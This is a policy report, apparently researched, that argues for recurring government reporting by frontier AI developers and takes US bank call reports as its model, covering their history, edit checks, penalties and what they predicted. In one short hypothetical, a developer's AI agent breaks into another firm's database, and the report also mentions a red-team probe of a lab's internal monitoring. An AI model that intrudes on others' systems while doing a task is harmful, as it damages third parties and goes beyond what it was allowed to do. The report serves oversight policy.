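# Mandatory periodic reporting for frontier AI developers, modeled on bank call reports

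## Why governments want recurring reports from frontier AI developers

Mandatory periodic reporting would require frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to file a standard report with a government agency on fixed dates, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The idea comes from the call report, a quarterly statement of condition that every US bank sends its regulators, who use it to monitor the bank between examinations. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train models above a legal threshold of computing power.

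A frontier AI developer knows which models it is training, what its strongest unreleased model can do and what work the company already uses that model for. Officials mostly learn these things when the company tells them. Once a product is on the market, they can also learn about it from customer complaints, researchers' tests, and scrutiny by journalists and competitors. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that officials have none of these other sources for a model used only inside the company.

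*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes companies using systems internally, sometimes for a long time before release, and argues that they may have strong reasons never to release their best future systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case in which Anthropic used its Mythos model widely inside the company during the later stages of development, and announced a large jump in the model's hacking ability before releasing it. Anthropic published both facts itself. Officials who rely on such announcements depend on the company to decide what to announce and when.

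Companies have published little detail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites a 2024 index that graded major developers on openness. On average, they scored 34% for training data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for the effects of their models once in use.

### Training runs, compute, evaluations and internal use

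An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is one continuous effort to produce or substantially change a model by adjusting those numbers. Developers usually pretrain a model on a huge body of text and other data, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

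US rules usually set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California counts compute from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and outside analysts thought in October 2025 that only a few models had passed the state's threshold.

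A chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second (a round number) would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need 116 days. A company has to plan a run of that size and budget for the chips and electricity beforehand.

Lawmakers care about what a model can do and what harm might follow, but nobody can measure either before the model exists. Training compute appeals to them largely because, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and data center operators may be able to confirm the figure. The reporting burden also falls on few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a handful can carry out frontier training runs, and that each makes one or two a year.

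Compute is only a rough measure of capability, though. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time at about six months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in about 20 months, which is equal to the gap between the European and American thresholds. Neither threshold counts the compute used for inference, or running a finished model, even though a model that makes many attempts at a problem or reasons about it for longer can do more than its training compute would suggest. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if the developer uses a lot of compute for inference.

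Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold works best as an easily applied first filter, and they advise against using it alone. For a reporting duty, missing a company is worse than including one needlessly, because officials learn nothing from the missed company, while needless inclusion only adds some paperwork. A harder problem is that developers report their own compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* surveys the American, European and British arrangements and finds no independent technical means of checking that a reported figure is right or that a company has disclosed every run.

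An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, developers test whether a model can find and exploit security holes in software, or how much AI research it can do unaided. A score means little without knowing how the test was run, and Bommasani and colleagues ask for clarity about how long outside testers had, how much access they had, and who paid them.

Internal use is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. The models and their permissions can differ a good deal from what customers get. Kwon and Casper describe employees working with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and companies giving models permissions that no outside user gets, such as the ability to launch training runs. Kwon and Casper restrict the term to systems available only within the company, while Charnock and colleagues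 include any model that does sensitive work there, even if the public can also buy access to it. Under the narrower definition, a model could drop out of a company's reports on the day it went on sale, while still doing the same research inside the company.

### Four ways for officials to learn

Governments can gather information about a developer through periodic filings, event reports, documents the developer keeps ready for inspection, and examinations. Following one imaginary developer through a year shows what each method leaves out.

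Suppose a developer devotes 20% of its inference compute to internal research in the first quarter, 35% in the second and 55% in the third. There is no accident or new product to trigger any other kind of report, but periodic filings are still due, and from three in a row officials can see that the company is handing more of its research to AI. Even a nil return, which states that there was nothing to report, is useful because it puts the company on record with a claim that can be false. However, officials don't see what happens between filings. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools daily throughout February. By March it may be a substantially different system. The regulator will also receive only a summary if that is all the law requires.

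In November, one of the developer's agents (a model that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) breaks into another firm's database. An event report, due within hours or days of an incident, gives officials the details weeks before the next quarterly filing. Event reporting also costs companies little, since they file only when something happens. But Bommasani and colleagues warn that people underreport even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and a company can report only what it notices. A year without event reports could mean that the year was safe or that the company wasn't looking for incidents. Event reports also don't show officials what normal operation looks like, which might have helped them see the accident coming.

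After the break-in, officials want to know whether the developer's own tests had pointed to the danger. If the law requires the company to keep its test records available for inspection, they can request the whole file, including methods, raw results and dates, which is far more detail than a quarterly form would contain. But the file stays with the company until an official asks for it, and officials can't ask about a model they don't know exists. Kwon and Casper argue that the problem is circular, because regulators need facts such as training compute to establish that a company falls under the law, but can't compel the company to disclose those facts until they have established it.

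Examination means inspection by officials with legal access to a firm's records, systems and staff. Examiners might compare the developer's data center logs with its filings and find a training run that no filing mentions. The other three methods rely on the company's own account, so they would not reliably reveal that run. In a voluntary exercise, David Rein of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Charnock and colleagues report that he discovered several new vulnerabilities. The exercise gives some idea of what a skilled outsider can find and how much expert time it takes. Officials cannot examine everything all the time, so they can use filings to help decide where to look.

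### What a recurring report could be for

Advocates hope for several different things from such a report, and a form that serves one purpose well may serve another badly.

The most obvious reason is early warning. Charnock and colleagues suggest watching for jumps in test scores and for shifts of compute and staff towards internal work. Both could be signs that AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems, is speeding up. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer reporting new biological or hacking abilities, after which national security experts could propose further tests. If a jump happens a week after one filing, officials won't see it until the next, unless a separate rule requires developers to report such events as they occur.

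Governments can compare developers only if every developer answers the same questions in the same units. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what share of their internal inference goes to the models that do sensitive work, but would let them measure it in operations, chip-hours or tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). The share can differ greatly depending on the unit. Suppose those models take ten times as many operations per token as the company's other models. If they handle 10% of the tokens, they account for about 53% of the operations, so two companies in identical positions could truthfully report 10% and 53%. When the answers are comparable, Kolt and colleagues expect outside scrutiny to push the less cautious companies to spend more on safety.

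Governments also want recurring reports as evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Reporting lets them act while they are still learning. Kolt and colleagues illustrate the alternative with the early drafts of the EU AI Act, which left out general-purpose models.

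The last purpose is to check insiders. Charnock and colleagues worry that a few people in a company could misuse a very capable internal system, or use it to gain power, without anyone outside knowing. If the company had to report who has access to its strongest model and which uses it forbids, someone outside would at least have those facts. This check is weak because the same insiders write the report, and weaker still if the report is confidential. Bommasani and colleagues often prefer publication, arguing that citizens, journalists and academics tend to be the first to spot a technology's harms, though they accept that some details should go only to a government agency or an auditor.

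Recurring reports also have drawbacks. Developers worry about trade secrets and reputation, and a store of such reports would be a target for spies. Kolt and colleagues themselves raise the objection most relevant to the design of a form, which is that a legal duty to hand over safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. If a form covered only bad results, it would favor the companies that looked least hard for them. Asking every company which tests it ran, and how, would remove part of that advantage.

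### Two proposals from 2024

Kolt and colleagues, ten researchers from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, made an early proposal for what developers should report and to whom. Only government would receive details of development and deployment, including current and upcoming training runs. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive descriptions of safeguards and information about risks and harms, including near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). An incident report, for example, would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture, compute and data. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which gives each company a reason to join and prevents free-riding.

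The proposal could work as a voluntary scheme or as law. In the voluntary version, developers might pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they report in good faith, and competitors might see reports with the company's name removed. In the legal version, lawmakers would shield companies from liability arising from what they disclose, punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, and pay for officials who can understand and protect the material. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether reports should be due a set number of days before or after a model's release, or when a model crosses some threshold of capability or risk.

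*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national database in which developers would register each qualifying model before its public release. Twice a year, they would update the entry or confirm that it was still accurate. Each entry would cover the developer, the model's size and architecture, the compute and data used to train it, the hardware, the security measures, any evaluation results and the monitoring after release. To limit the work, developers could group models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable.

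The precedents for a registry of frontier models are the US Food and Drug Administration's registries of drugs, medical devices and food facilities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's registry of products that contain nuclear material. Registration would not be a license, and developers would mostly submit information they already have. A company that failed to register would face a fine set as a percentage of its turnover, and businesses that use frontier models would have to check that the models were registered. The twice-yearly confirmation is close to a periodic filing. But the duty to register would begin only with public release, so the database would never include the models officials know least about, which are those a company keeps for its own use.

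### The position in December 2026

The main reporting rules for frontier developers are state laws on transparency and incident reporting and the EU AI Act's documentation and reporting duties. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to CIO Dive, although the state opened its registration portal in November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), takes effect in 2027. The 2023 federal executive order that tied reporting to the 10^26 threshold is no longer in force.

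## How the bank call report works

The call report, officially the Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income, sets out what a bank owns, owes and has earned. The everyday name dates from the nineteenth century, when the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises national banks, would "call" for reports as of dates he chose.

### From surprise calls to fixed dates

In 1863, Congress created national banks, which are banks with a federal charter, and required each to send the Comptroller a report on the first day of every quarter and publish it in a local newspaper. Depositors had good reason to read it because banks often failed and there was no deposit insurance. *"Window Dressing" in Bank Reports* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1963) records testimony that a typical customer then was a merchant, manufacturer or well-to-do farmer and could study the report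 and move to a stronger bank.

At first, banks knew the reporting dates in advance. Senator Sherman complained in 1869 that the reports were "generally doctored up or prepared for these reports". Banks cut back just before each date and expanded again after it, which made the country's supply of currency visibly shrink and grow. Congress responded that year by requiring at least five reports a year, each showing a bank's position on a past date that the Comptroller would choose. If a bank learns on the 10th of the month that it must report its position on the 3rd, it can lie about that position but can no longer change it. For the next 45 years, Comptrollers apparently made only surprise calls, and they seldom used the same date two years in a row.

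Fixed dates returned by custom, without a change in the law. From about 1914, Comptrollers almost always called for reports as of the last business days of June and December. They told the other banking agencies beforehand so that state authorities could ask their own banks for figures for the same day. Only six June and December calls between 1914 and 1961 fell on other days. The committee found no such pattern for calls at other times of year, though Time's *First Call*, a news item from the 1930s, describes regular calls at the end of every quarter until 1931.

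In 1960 Congress required every bank with federal deposit insurance to file four reports a year, on dates chosen by a majority of the heads of the three federal banking agencies. The agencies would also use the reports to calculate insurance premiums, and lawmakers expected surprise dates to stop banks from artificially lowering their premiums. The agencies still asked for June figures as of the end of the month.

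Meanwhile, window dressing had spread. In one version, bank A deposits $1 million with bank B, B deposits $1 million with bank C, and C deposits $1 million with A. All three look $1 million larger on the reporting date, then undo the deposits. The trick took three banks because two banks with deposits at each other had to report only the net amount. This was not a crime, because the deposits existed on that day and the banks recorded them accurately.

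The agencies called for reports as of Friday, December 28, 1962, and many large banks also published voluntary figures as of December 31. Over those three days, deposits at the hundred largest banks rose from $121 billion to almost $129 billion, and at one bank they rose by 34%. Agency officials agreed that most of the increases were window dressing. About half of the 200 largest banks were believed to do it, mainly to rank higher in lists of banks by size, although the committee found no valid statistics on how common it was.

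Officials disagreed about the remedy. In June 1963 the Comptroller proposed a call date of June 14, but the heads of the other two agencies outvoted him. J. L. Robertson, a governor of the Federal Reserve, thought people expected too much of surprise calls, because banks would still dress up the year-end statements they published voluntarily. Even the Comptroller planned to ask Congress for fixed dates in June and December. In between, he would have made national banks publish averages of their deposits and loans at random dates.

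The reporting dates are now predictable. Under the *General Instructions* (2023) of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the agencies agree on a common form, every bank reports as of the last calendar day of each quarter. A shared date makes the figures of thousands of banks comparable, but it also lets banks improve their balance sheets temporarily before they report, which Congress tried to prevent in 1869.

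The modern form limits that problem with a schedule of quarterly averages. Suppose a bank with $100 million of capital has $1,250 million of assets, then cuts them to $1,000 million on the last day of a 90-day quarter. Its capital is 10% of its assets on that day, but only about 8% of its average assets over the quarter. Regulators use the average to calculate the leverage ratio, a basic measure of a bank's strength. The Comptroller can still demand extra reports as of other dates, or a special report from a single bank, under the U.S. Code's *Reports to Comptroller of the Currency*.

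### Who files which form

Four sections of the US Code require banks to file the report, one for each legal category of bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises each bank, depending on its category. All three agencies use the same set of forms, which comes in three lengths. The hours in the table are the agencies' estimates of the average time a bank needs for each quarterly filing, published in the Federal Register notice *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2025).

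| Form | Which banks use it | Hours per filing |
|---|---|---|
| FFIEC 031 | Banks with foreign offices, banks with $100 billion or more in assets, and any others under the capital rules for the largest banks | 86.25 |
| FFIEC 041 | Banks with only domestic offices and less than $100 billion in assets | 55.56 |
| FFIEC 051 | Banks with only domestic offices and less than $5 billion in assets, if they choose it over the 041 | 34.99 |

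A bank's assets on June 30 determine which form it files from the following March, so a growing bank has about nine months to prepare. The supervisor can require a small bank to file the longer FFIEC 041 if it does a lot of trading, securitization or other complex business, because the short form has few questions about those activities.

Within each form, further size thresholds add questions. At $1 billion in assets, a bank must start estimating how much of its deposits exceeds the insurance limit. At $10 billion, it must break down its loans to financial companies that don't take deposits. A bank that crosses one of the main size thresholds must usually keep answering the extra questions until its assets have stayed below that threshold for four quarters in a row.

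### What the form contains

The FFIEC's *Instructions for Preparation of Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income* (2024) cover 27 schedules, or parts, three of which appear only on the FFIEC 031 form. Schedule RC is the balance sheet and Schedule RI is the income statement. Many of the others break down a line in one of those two.

Schedule RC-C divides the bank's loans by type, such as mortgages, farm loans and business loans. Schedule RC-N lists loans with late payments, separating those 30 to 89 days late from those 90 days or more late. It has another column for "nonaccrual" loans, on which the bank has stopped counting unpaid interest as income. Schedule RI-B covers loans the bank has written off. Schedule RC-L covers derivatives and promises to lend, which can cause losses even though they don't appear on the balance sheet as loans. In Schedule RC-R, the bank calculates its capital,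 the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund lose anything, and compares it with its assets.

These figures are comparable across banks only because the agencies define them in detail. Banks follow US accounting standards, and where those standards allow several treatments, the agencies sometimes prescribe one. The instruction book has a long glossary for terms that need longer explanations. If a bank and its supervisor interpret an instruction differently, the supervisor can require the bank to use the official interpretation and refile earlier reports.

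The agencies also require a bank to combine its figures with those of its significant majority-owned subsidiaries and remove any loans or deposits between them. Without this rule, a bank could look larger by lending to a subsidiary or healthier by moving bad loans into one.

### A filing with a mistake in it

Banks had until October 30 to file their call reports for the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, according to the FDIC's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income (Call Report) for Second Quarter 2026* (2026), a letter that the three agencies sent to bank chief executives. Banks with more than one full foreign office had until November 4. The agencies grant no extensions.

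The bank has $1,000 million in assets. In simplified form, and in millions of dollars, two of its schedules should look like this:

| Schedule RC (balance sheet) | | Schedule RC-C (loans by type) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 100 | Real estate loans | 400 |
| Securities | 200 | Business loans | 150 |
| Loans | 650 | Consumer loans | 100 |
| Other assets | 50 | | |
| **Total assets** | **1,000** | **Total loans** | **650** |

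The other side of the balance sheet has $850 million of deposits, $50 million of other debts and $100 million of capital, which also add up to $1,000 million.

If an employee types $105 million instead of $150 million for business loans in Schedule RC-C, which lists loans by type, the balance sheet still balances, so nobody reading it alone would notice. But the loans in the schedule add up to $605 million, while the balance sheet shows $650 million. The bank's reporting software compares the two totals and flags the $45 million gap.

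This comparison is an edit check. The FFIEC publishes the full list of these checks before each quarter ends, so a bank can test its report before sending it. Older FFIEC guidelines distinguish three types. Reportability edits find missing items, validity edits find figures that must be wrong, and quality edits find figures that might be wrong. The $45 million gap would fail a validity edit, and the bank would have to correct it. The Central Data Repository, an online system, has received the reports since October 2005, according to the FFIEC's *Help Topics*. It rejects any report that fails a validity edit. The bank then gets a notice that lists each failed check in plain English with the computed values, according to the FFIEC's *Managing Call Reports*.

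Suppose the bank's business loans 30 to 89 days late have risen from $3 million to $30 million since the previous quarter. Somebody may have typed an extra zero, or a large borrower may have missed a payment. A quality edit can flag the jump, but software can't determine the cause. The bank must either correct the figure or explain it, for example by writing that a borrower that owes $27 million missed its August payment. Under the procedure in the FFIEC's *Data Editing*, an analyst assigned to the bank then reviews the figures and explanations.

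These tests can be simple. Banks report income as a running total for the year, which normally only goes up. In *Call Report Vendor Software Requirements Quality & Intraseries Edits* (2002), the Federal Reserve Board and FDIC therefore tested whether certain income items had fallen more than $2,000 below the previous quarter's figure.

Edit checks compare the numbers in a report only with one another and with earlier reports. If the bank's records wrongly show a $27 million loan as paid up to date, the schedules will agree with one another and the report will pass. An examiner would have to look at the loan file to discover the problem.

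### Signatures, corrections and penalties

The bank's chief financial officer signs a declaration that the report is correct. At least three directors must also attest to it, or two at a state bank outside the Federal Reserve System. A bank can hire a software company to prepare and send the report but remains responsible for its accuracy. The bank keeps the signed copy and the working papers for three years, so examiners can trace a reported figure back to the records behind it.

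A bank that finds a mistake after filing corrects the data, reruns the edit checks and resubmits the report. The supervisor can also order an amendment if an error is significant. A measurement error is significant if it could influence the decisions of people who use the report.

Banks may not use amendments to backdate transactions. The FFIEC's *Supplemental Instructions* (2026) address bonds that a bank moves from "available for sale" to "held to maturity". The balance sheet shows available-for-sale bonds at market value and held-to-maturity bonds at roughly what the bank paid, so the move can keep later price falls off the balance sheet. A bank that moved its bonds in August might want to amend its June report to show them as already moved. The FFIEC forbids this unless the bank has evidence of the actual date of the transfer.

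Late and false reports carry civil fines. For national banks, federal law sets three levels of daily fine, which the government raises for inflation. Before those increases, the maximum is $2,000 a day for an inadvertent error or a very short delay at a bank with reasonable procedures, and $20,000 a day for other violations. A bank that knowingly or recklessly files a false report faces up to $1 million or 1% of its assets a day, whichever is less. A bank may also be penalized for lateness if the data repository rejects its report and it resubmits after the deadline.

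Making a false entry to deceive the agencies is a crime. The maximum prison sentence was five years in 1963, when the House committee examined window dressing, and is now 30 years. The signatures help prosecutors, who can start with the named people who vouched for the figures.

### What the public can see

The FFIEC posts each bank's report on a public website soon after accepting it. It leaves out only a few items, including what the bank pays for deposit insurance, some of the data used to set that price, and certain reserves for claims over mortgages the bank has sold. The agencies also keep the bank's explanations for quality edits confidential. A reader of the invented bank's report would see the $30 million of late business loans but not the note about the borrower.

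The agencies also withhold each bank's figures for loans 30 to 89 days late, which are among the earliest signs of trouble, but only for periods before March 2001. A bank that wants to keep another item secret must apply in writing before it files and show exactly what harm publication would do. The FFIEC warns that merely asserting competitive harm is not enough.

Because call reports are published, they form an unusually long public record. The OCC compiled the early balance sheets into an annual report to Congress, and the dataset *Historical Call Reports* (2026) contains them for every national bank from 1863 to 1941.

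### What supervisors do with the figures

Supervisors use call reports to follow a bank's condition between occasional on-site examinations, a practice called off-site monitoring. A bank examined every 18 months files about six call reports between examinations. In September 2026 the agencies made more small banks eligible for that schedule, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026).

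Supervisors compare the bank with its own past and with similar banks. The FFIEC turns each call report into a standard set of ratios, the Uniform Bank Performance Report, which also gives the averages for a peer group of banks of about the same size. At the invented bank, $30 million of the $150 million in business loans, or 20%, is 30 to 89 days late. If the average for its peers is 2%, supervisors have a reason to call the bank now. At the next examination, they can read the business loan files first and spend less time on the consumer loans, which look normal. This example doesn't show how reliably such signals appear before a bank gets into serious trouble.

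The FDIC also uses the reports to price deposit insurance. It multiplies a bank's assessment base, roughly its average assets minus its average capital, by a rate that depends on how risky the bank appears. For the invented bank, the base would be about $900 million. The bank would pay $450,000 a year at an invented rate of 0.05%, and $900,000 at 0.10%. The FDIC uses call report data for both the base and the rate, so a bank that understates its size or risks may underpay for insurance. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting these charges because its insurance fund was in good health, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*.

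Call report data also has uses beyond monitoring individual banks. Federal law generally bars an interstate merger that would leave one bank with more than 10% of the country's insured-bank deposits, and the agencies use the data to check this. The Federal Reserve uses it for monetary policy. The FDIC (2026) combines the reports to describe the whole industry. On August 25, it announced that 4,238 institutions had earned $90.1 billion between April and June. Eight weeks after the end of the quarter is fast for figures from so many companies, but a problem that began in early April could have been more than four months old by then.

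### The cost of filing and recent changes

By the agencies' 2025 estimates, 4,476 banks spend a total of about 726,000 hours a year on call reports. That is about 41 hours per filing, or roughly one employee's working week per bank each quarter.

Banks disagree about how burdensome the call report is. In early 2026 the American Bankers Association sent the agencies more than 70 recommendations for reducing the burden (*ABA submits recommendations for streamlining Call Report process*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). But FinPro (2026), a consultancy, told the agencies that most of the banks it asked already had systems for producing the report and did not consider it a large burden. FinPro also cited an assessment by another bankers' association that the short form had brought little relief, because most of the questions the agencies removed had never applied to small banks.

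How much work a question takes to answer may depend largely on whether the bank already keeps the data. In the Federal Register notice *Request for Information* (2025), the agencies note that at some banks the data don't flow automatically from the main computer systems into the form, so employees have to adjust figures by hand. FinPro found that most of the extra items it discussed with banks would add no burden because the banks had the data readily available.

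Recent changes to the form have been small. Since the report for December 31, 2025, banks that ease a loan's terms for a struggling borrower have had to list the loan for 12 months afterward, according to an agency letter reposted by Compliance Alliance. The report for June 30, 2026 added two lines to the 031 about leverage buffers, which are capital above the minimum. Only banks in the largest international banking groups fill in these lines, and the agencies expected them to add an average of about eight minutes to each 031 filing.

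Those two lines took almost a year to introduce. The agencies proposed them in July 2025 and received no comments specifically about them. But the agencies first had to finish the capital rule that the lines depended on, and then published a second notice in December.

The agencies may make larger changes to the call report. Every five years, they must review the form and remove any items they no longer need and the law doesn't require. The next review is due in 2027. To prepare for it, they asked banks 21 questions in December 2025, including which items take the most time and whether banks well above $5 billion in assets should be able to use the short form. In their July 2026 letter, the agencies said they planned to propose revisions based on the answers and the review.

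## What call reports have caught and what they have missed

The best early test of call reports came in the late 1980s, when banks were failing in large numbers and many had gone several years without an examination. Researchers could therefore check whether an old examination or a recent filing gave better warning of failure.

### Filings against examination ratings

After an examination, US supervisors rate a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (likely to fail soon). Until 1997 they called this a CAMEL rating, after its five components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. That year they added sensitivity to market risk, and it became CAMELS.

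Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, compared these ratings with a statistical model that used only call report figures. The model was a probit, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. It used seven figures, each as a share of the bank's assets: equity, net income, investment securities, large certificates of deposit, foreclosed property, and two kinds of bad loans. Cole and Gunther fitted the model to figures from the end of 1985 and the failures that followed. They then entered the figures for the end of 1987 and ranked banks by their predicted chance of failing between April 1988 and March 1990, which tested the model on failures it had not been fitted to.

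They had ratings for 9,880 banks, of which 244 failed in those two years. They ranked the same banks by examination rating, breaking ties by the average of the five components, and counted how many failures fell in the worst tenth of each ranking. A random ranking would put about 10% of the failures there.

| Banks included, by date of the figures behind their rating | Number of banks | Failures in worst tenth by rating | Failures in worst tenth by model |
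|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Third quarter of 1987 or later | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Second quarter of 1987 or later | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| First quarter of 1987 or later | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All banks | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Fresh ratings were slightly better than the model, but they lost that advantage within about half a year. The published version, *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998), dates the noticeable decline to the second or third quarter after the rating. The last row probably exaggerates the model's general advantage. Supervisors usually examined known problem banks twice a year, so a bank with a rating from 1986 had most likely looked healthy then. If it later failed, its condition had changed since the rating, and a recent filing had a good chance of showing the change.

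The model also raised many false alarms. Of the 988 banks it ranked in the worst tenth of all 9,880, about 215 failed and about 773 survived the two years. That is accurate enough for deciding which banks to visit first, but not for deciding to close one.

Cole and Gunther point out that the ratings were never meant to predict failure. Supervisors try to rescue the banks they rate badly, and each successful rescue looks like a false alarm. The model was also accurate partly because examiners make banks write off bad loans, and the losses then appear in the call report. A model of this kind needs data on 50 to 100 failures. Frontier AI has too few recorded disasters to provide that, and even banking had only 11 failures in 1994.

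More recent evidence fits the same pattern. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations from 2000 to 2023, a period in which about 550 of some 10,000 banks failed. Ratings tended to predict failure within a year better than call report ratios did, while simple ratios were better predictors over longer horizons. The short-term result slightly overstates how well ratings predict failure, because supervisors usually decide when a failing bank closes, so when they give a bank a 5 they are partly forecasting their own decision.

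### How much banks understate their losses

A bank has to estimate how much its borrowers will fail to repay and set aside that amount, called a loan loss provision. If it sets aside too little, its income and capital look better than they are, and edit checks can't catch this.

Gunther and Moore (2002), in *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams*, measured how often banks later corrected such figures. They compared 25,514 year-end call reports from 1996 to 1998, as on file about 75 days after the reporting date, with the versions on file in May 2000. Of the banks that examiners visited in the first quarter after the reporting date, 6.3% had lowered their capital figure, compared with 2.8% of banks with no examination that year. The share was 18.2% among banks that examiners visited in the first quarter and downgraded.

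Those differences alone don't prove that examiners caused the corrections, since weak banks get more visits and may also make more mistakes. Gunther and Moore therefore used only the variation in timing that comes from the examination schedule. Regulators must examine each bank every 12 or 18 months, so a bank near the end of its cycle can expect a visit soon, whatever its condition. They estimated that an examination in the first half of the year raised the chance of an upward correction to loan loss provisions by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the year. This effect is small, but these were calm years for banks, and the corrections that did occur were large. Examined banks that raised their provisions cut their reported capital by more than 0.5% of assets on average, or over $5 million for a bank with $1 billion in assets.

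Failing banks' original filings could badly overstate their equity. Correia and colleagues found that equity fell by about 9 percentage points of assets over the five years before failure, and about 4 of those points appeared only after the banks revised their reports. Banks within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising their equity downward in the quarter after an examination, and almost none revised it upward.

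*Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?* (Costello, Granja and Weber, 2019) found that banks under strict state regulators were more likely to restate their call reports. The paper measured strictness by comparing state regulators' ratings with those that federal regulators gave the same banks. The data cover 2001 to 2010, according to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, and the effect became stronger in 2007, at the first signs of the housing crisis, when early corrections would have been most useful. It weakened after 2008, perhaps because lenient regulators had become more watchful.

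None of these studies can distinguish lies from wishful thinking. They also count only errors that somebody found, so the true rate of misreporting must be higher.

### Accurate figures for an unusual day

Window dressing, like that of December 1962, is harder to correct than a false entry because the figures are true.

A modern example comes from the market for repos, which are very short loans secured by bonds. In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015), the economist Benjamin Munyan estimated that at the end of every quarter, non-US banks pulled an average of $170 billion out of one large part of the US repo market, about a tenth of that part's size, and then returned. Many of these banks came from countries that calculated leverage from the quarter-end balance sheet alone. US banks had less to gain from doing this because their leverage ratio uses average assets over the quarter.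 Some incentive remains, because the call report requires averages for only some items.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology and life science companies and the funds that invested in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited their cash, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw money. On March 8, 2023, SVB's parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the following day. California's bank regulator closed SVB on March 10.

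Two figures in SVB's call reports, read together, showed the danger. The first was the market value of its held-to-maturity bonds. SVB put most of its bonds in this category, which kept their fall in value off the balance sheet, but the schedule on securities still gave their market value. At the end of 2022, that was about $15 billion below their balance-sheet value, while the parent company's equity was about $16 billion, so selling all those bonds would have wiped out nearly all of its capital. The second figure was the share of deposits above the insurance limit, which was about 94%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

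Either figure alone might have been tolerable. A bank can wait for its bonds to pay back in full if its depositors stay. But SVB's depositors stood to lose money if they stayed too long, and if enough of them left, the bank would have to sell its bonds.

The December figures were due around the beginning of February, about five weeks before the failure. The September figures, due around the beginning of November, already showed a loss of about the same size, so supervisors had more than four months to respond.

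They could still have missed the problem by relying on indicators designed for earlier crises. In Cole and Gunther's model, large securities holdings lower a bank's predicted chance of failure, because a bank can normally sell securities quickly. SVB's bonds would therefore have lowered its predicted chance of failure. The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, describes a similar mistake in its review of the failure. Fed supervisors commonly looked at "core" deposits as a share of assets for banks of SVB's earlier size. That measure leaves out brokered deposits and large fixed-term deposits but includes large uninsured accounts that customers can empty at any time. SVB's funding looked stable by this measure, and in May 2021 its supervisors rated its liquidity "strong".

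Examiners also had information that call reports did not contain. SVB had broken its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay, and over the same period it removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, and its managers switched to less conservative assumptions. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

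The review gives several reasons why supervisors were slow to act:

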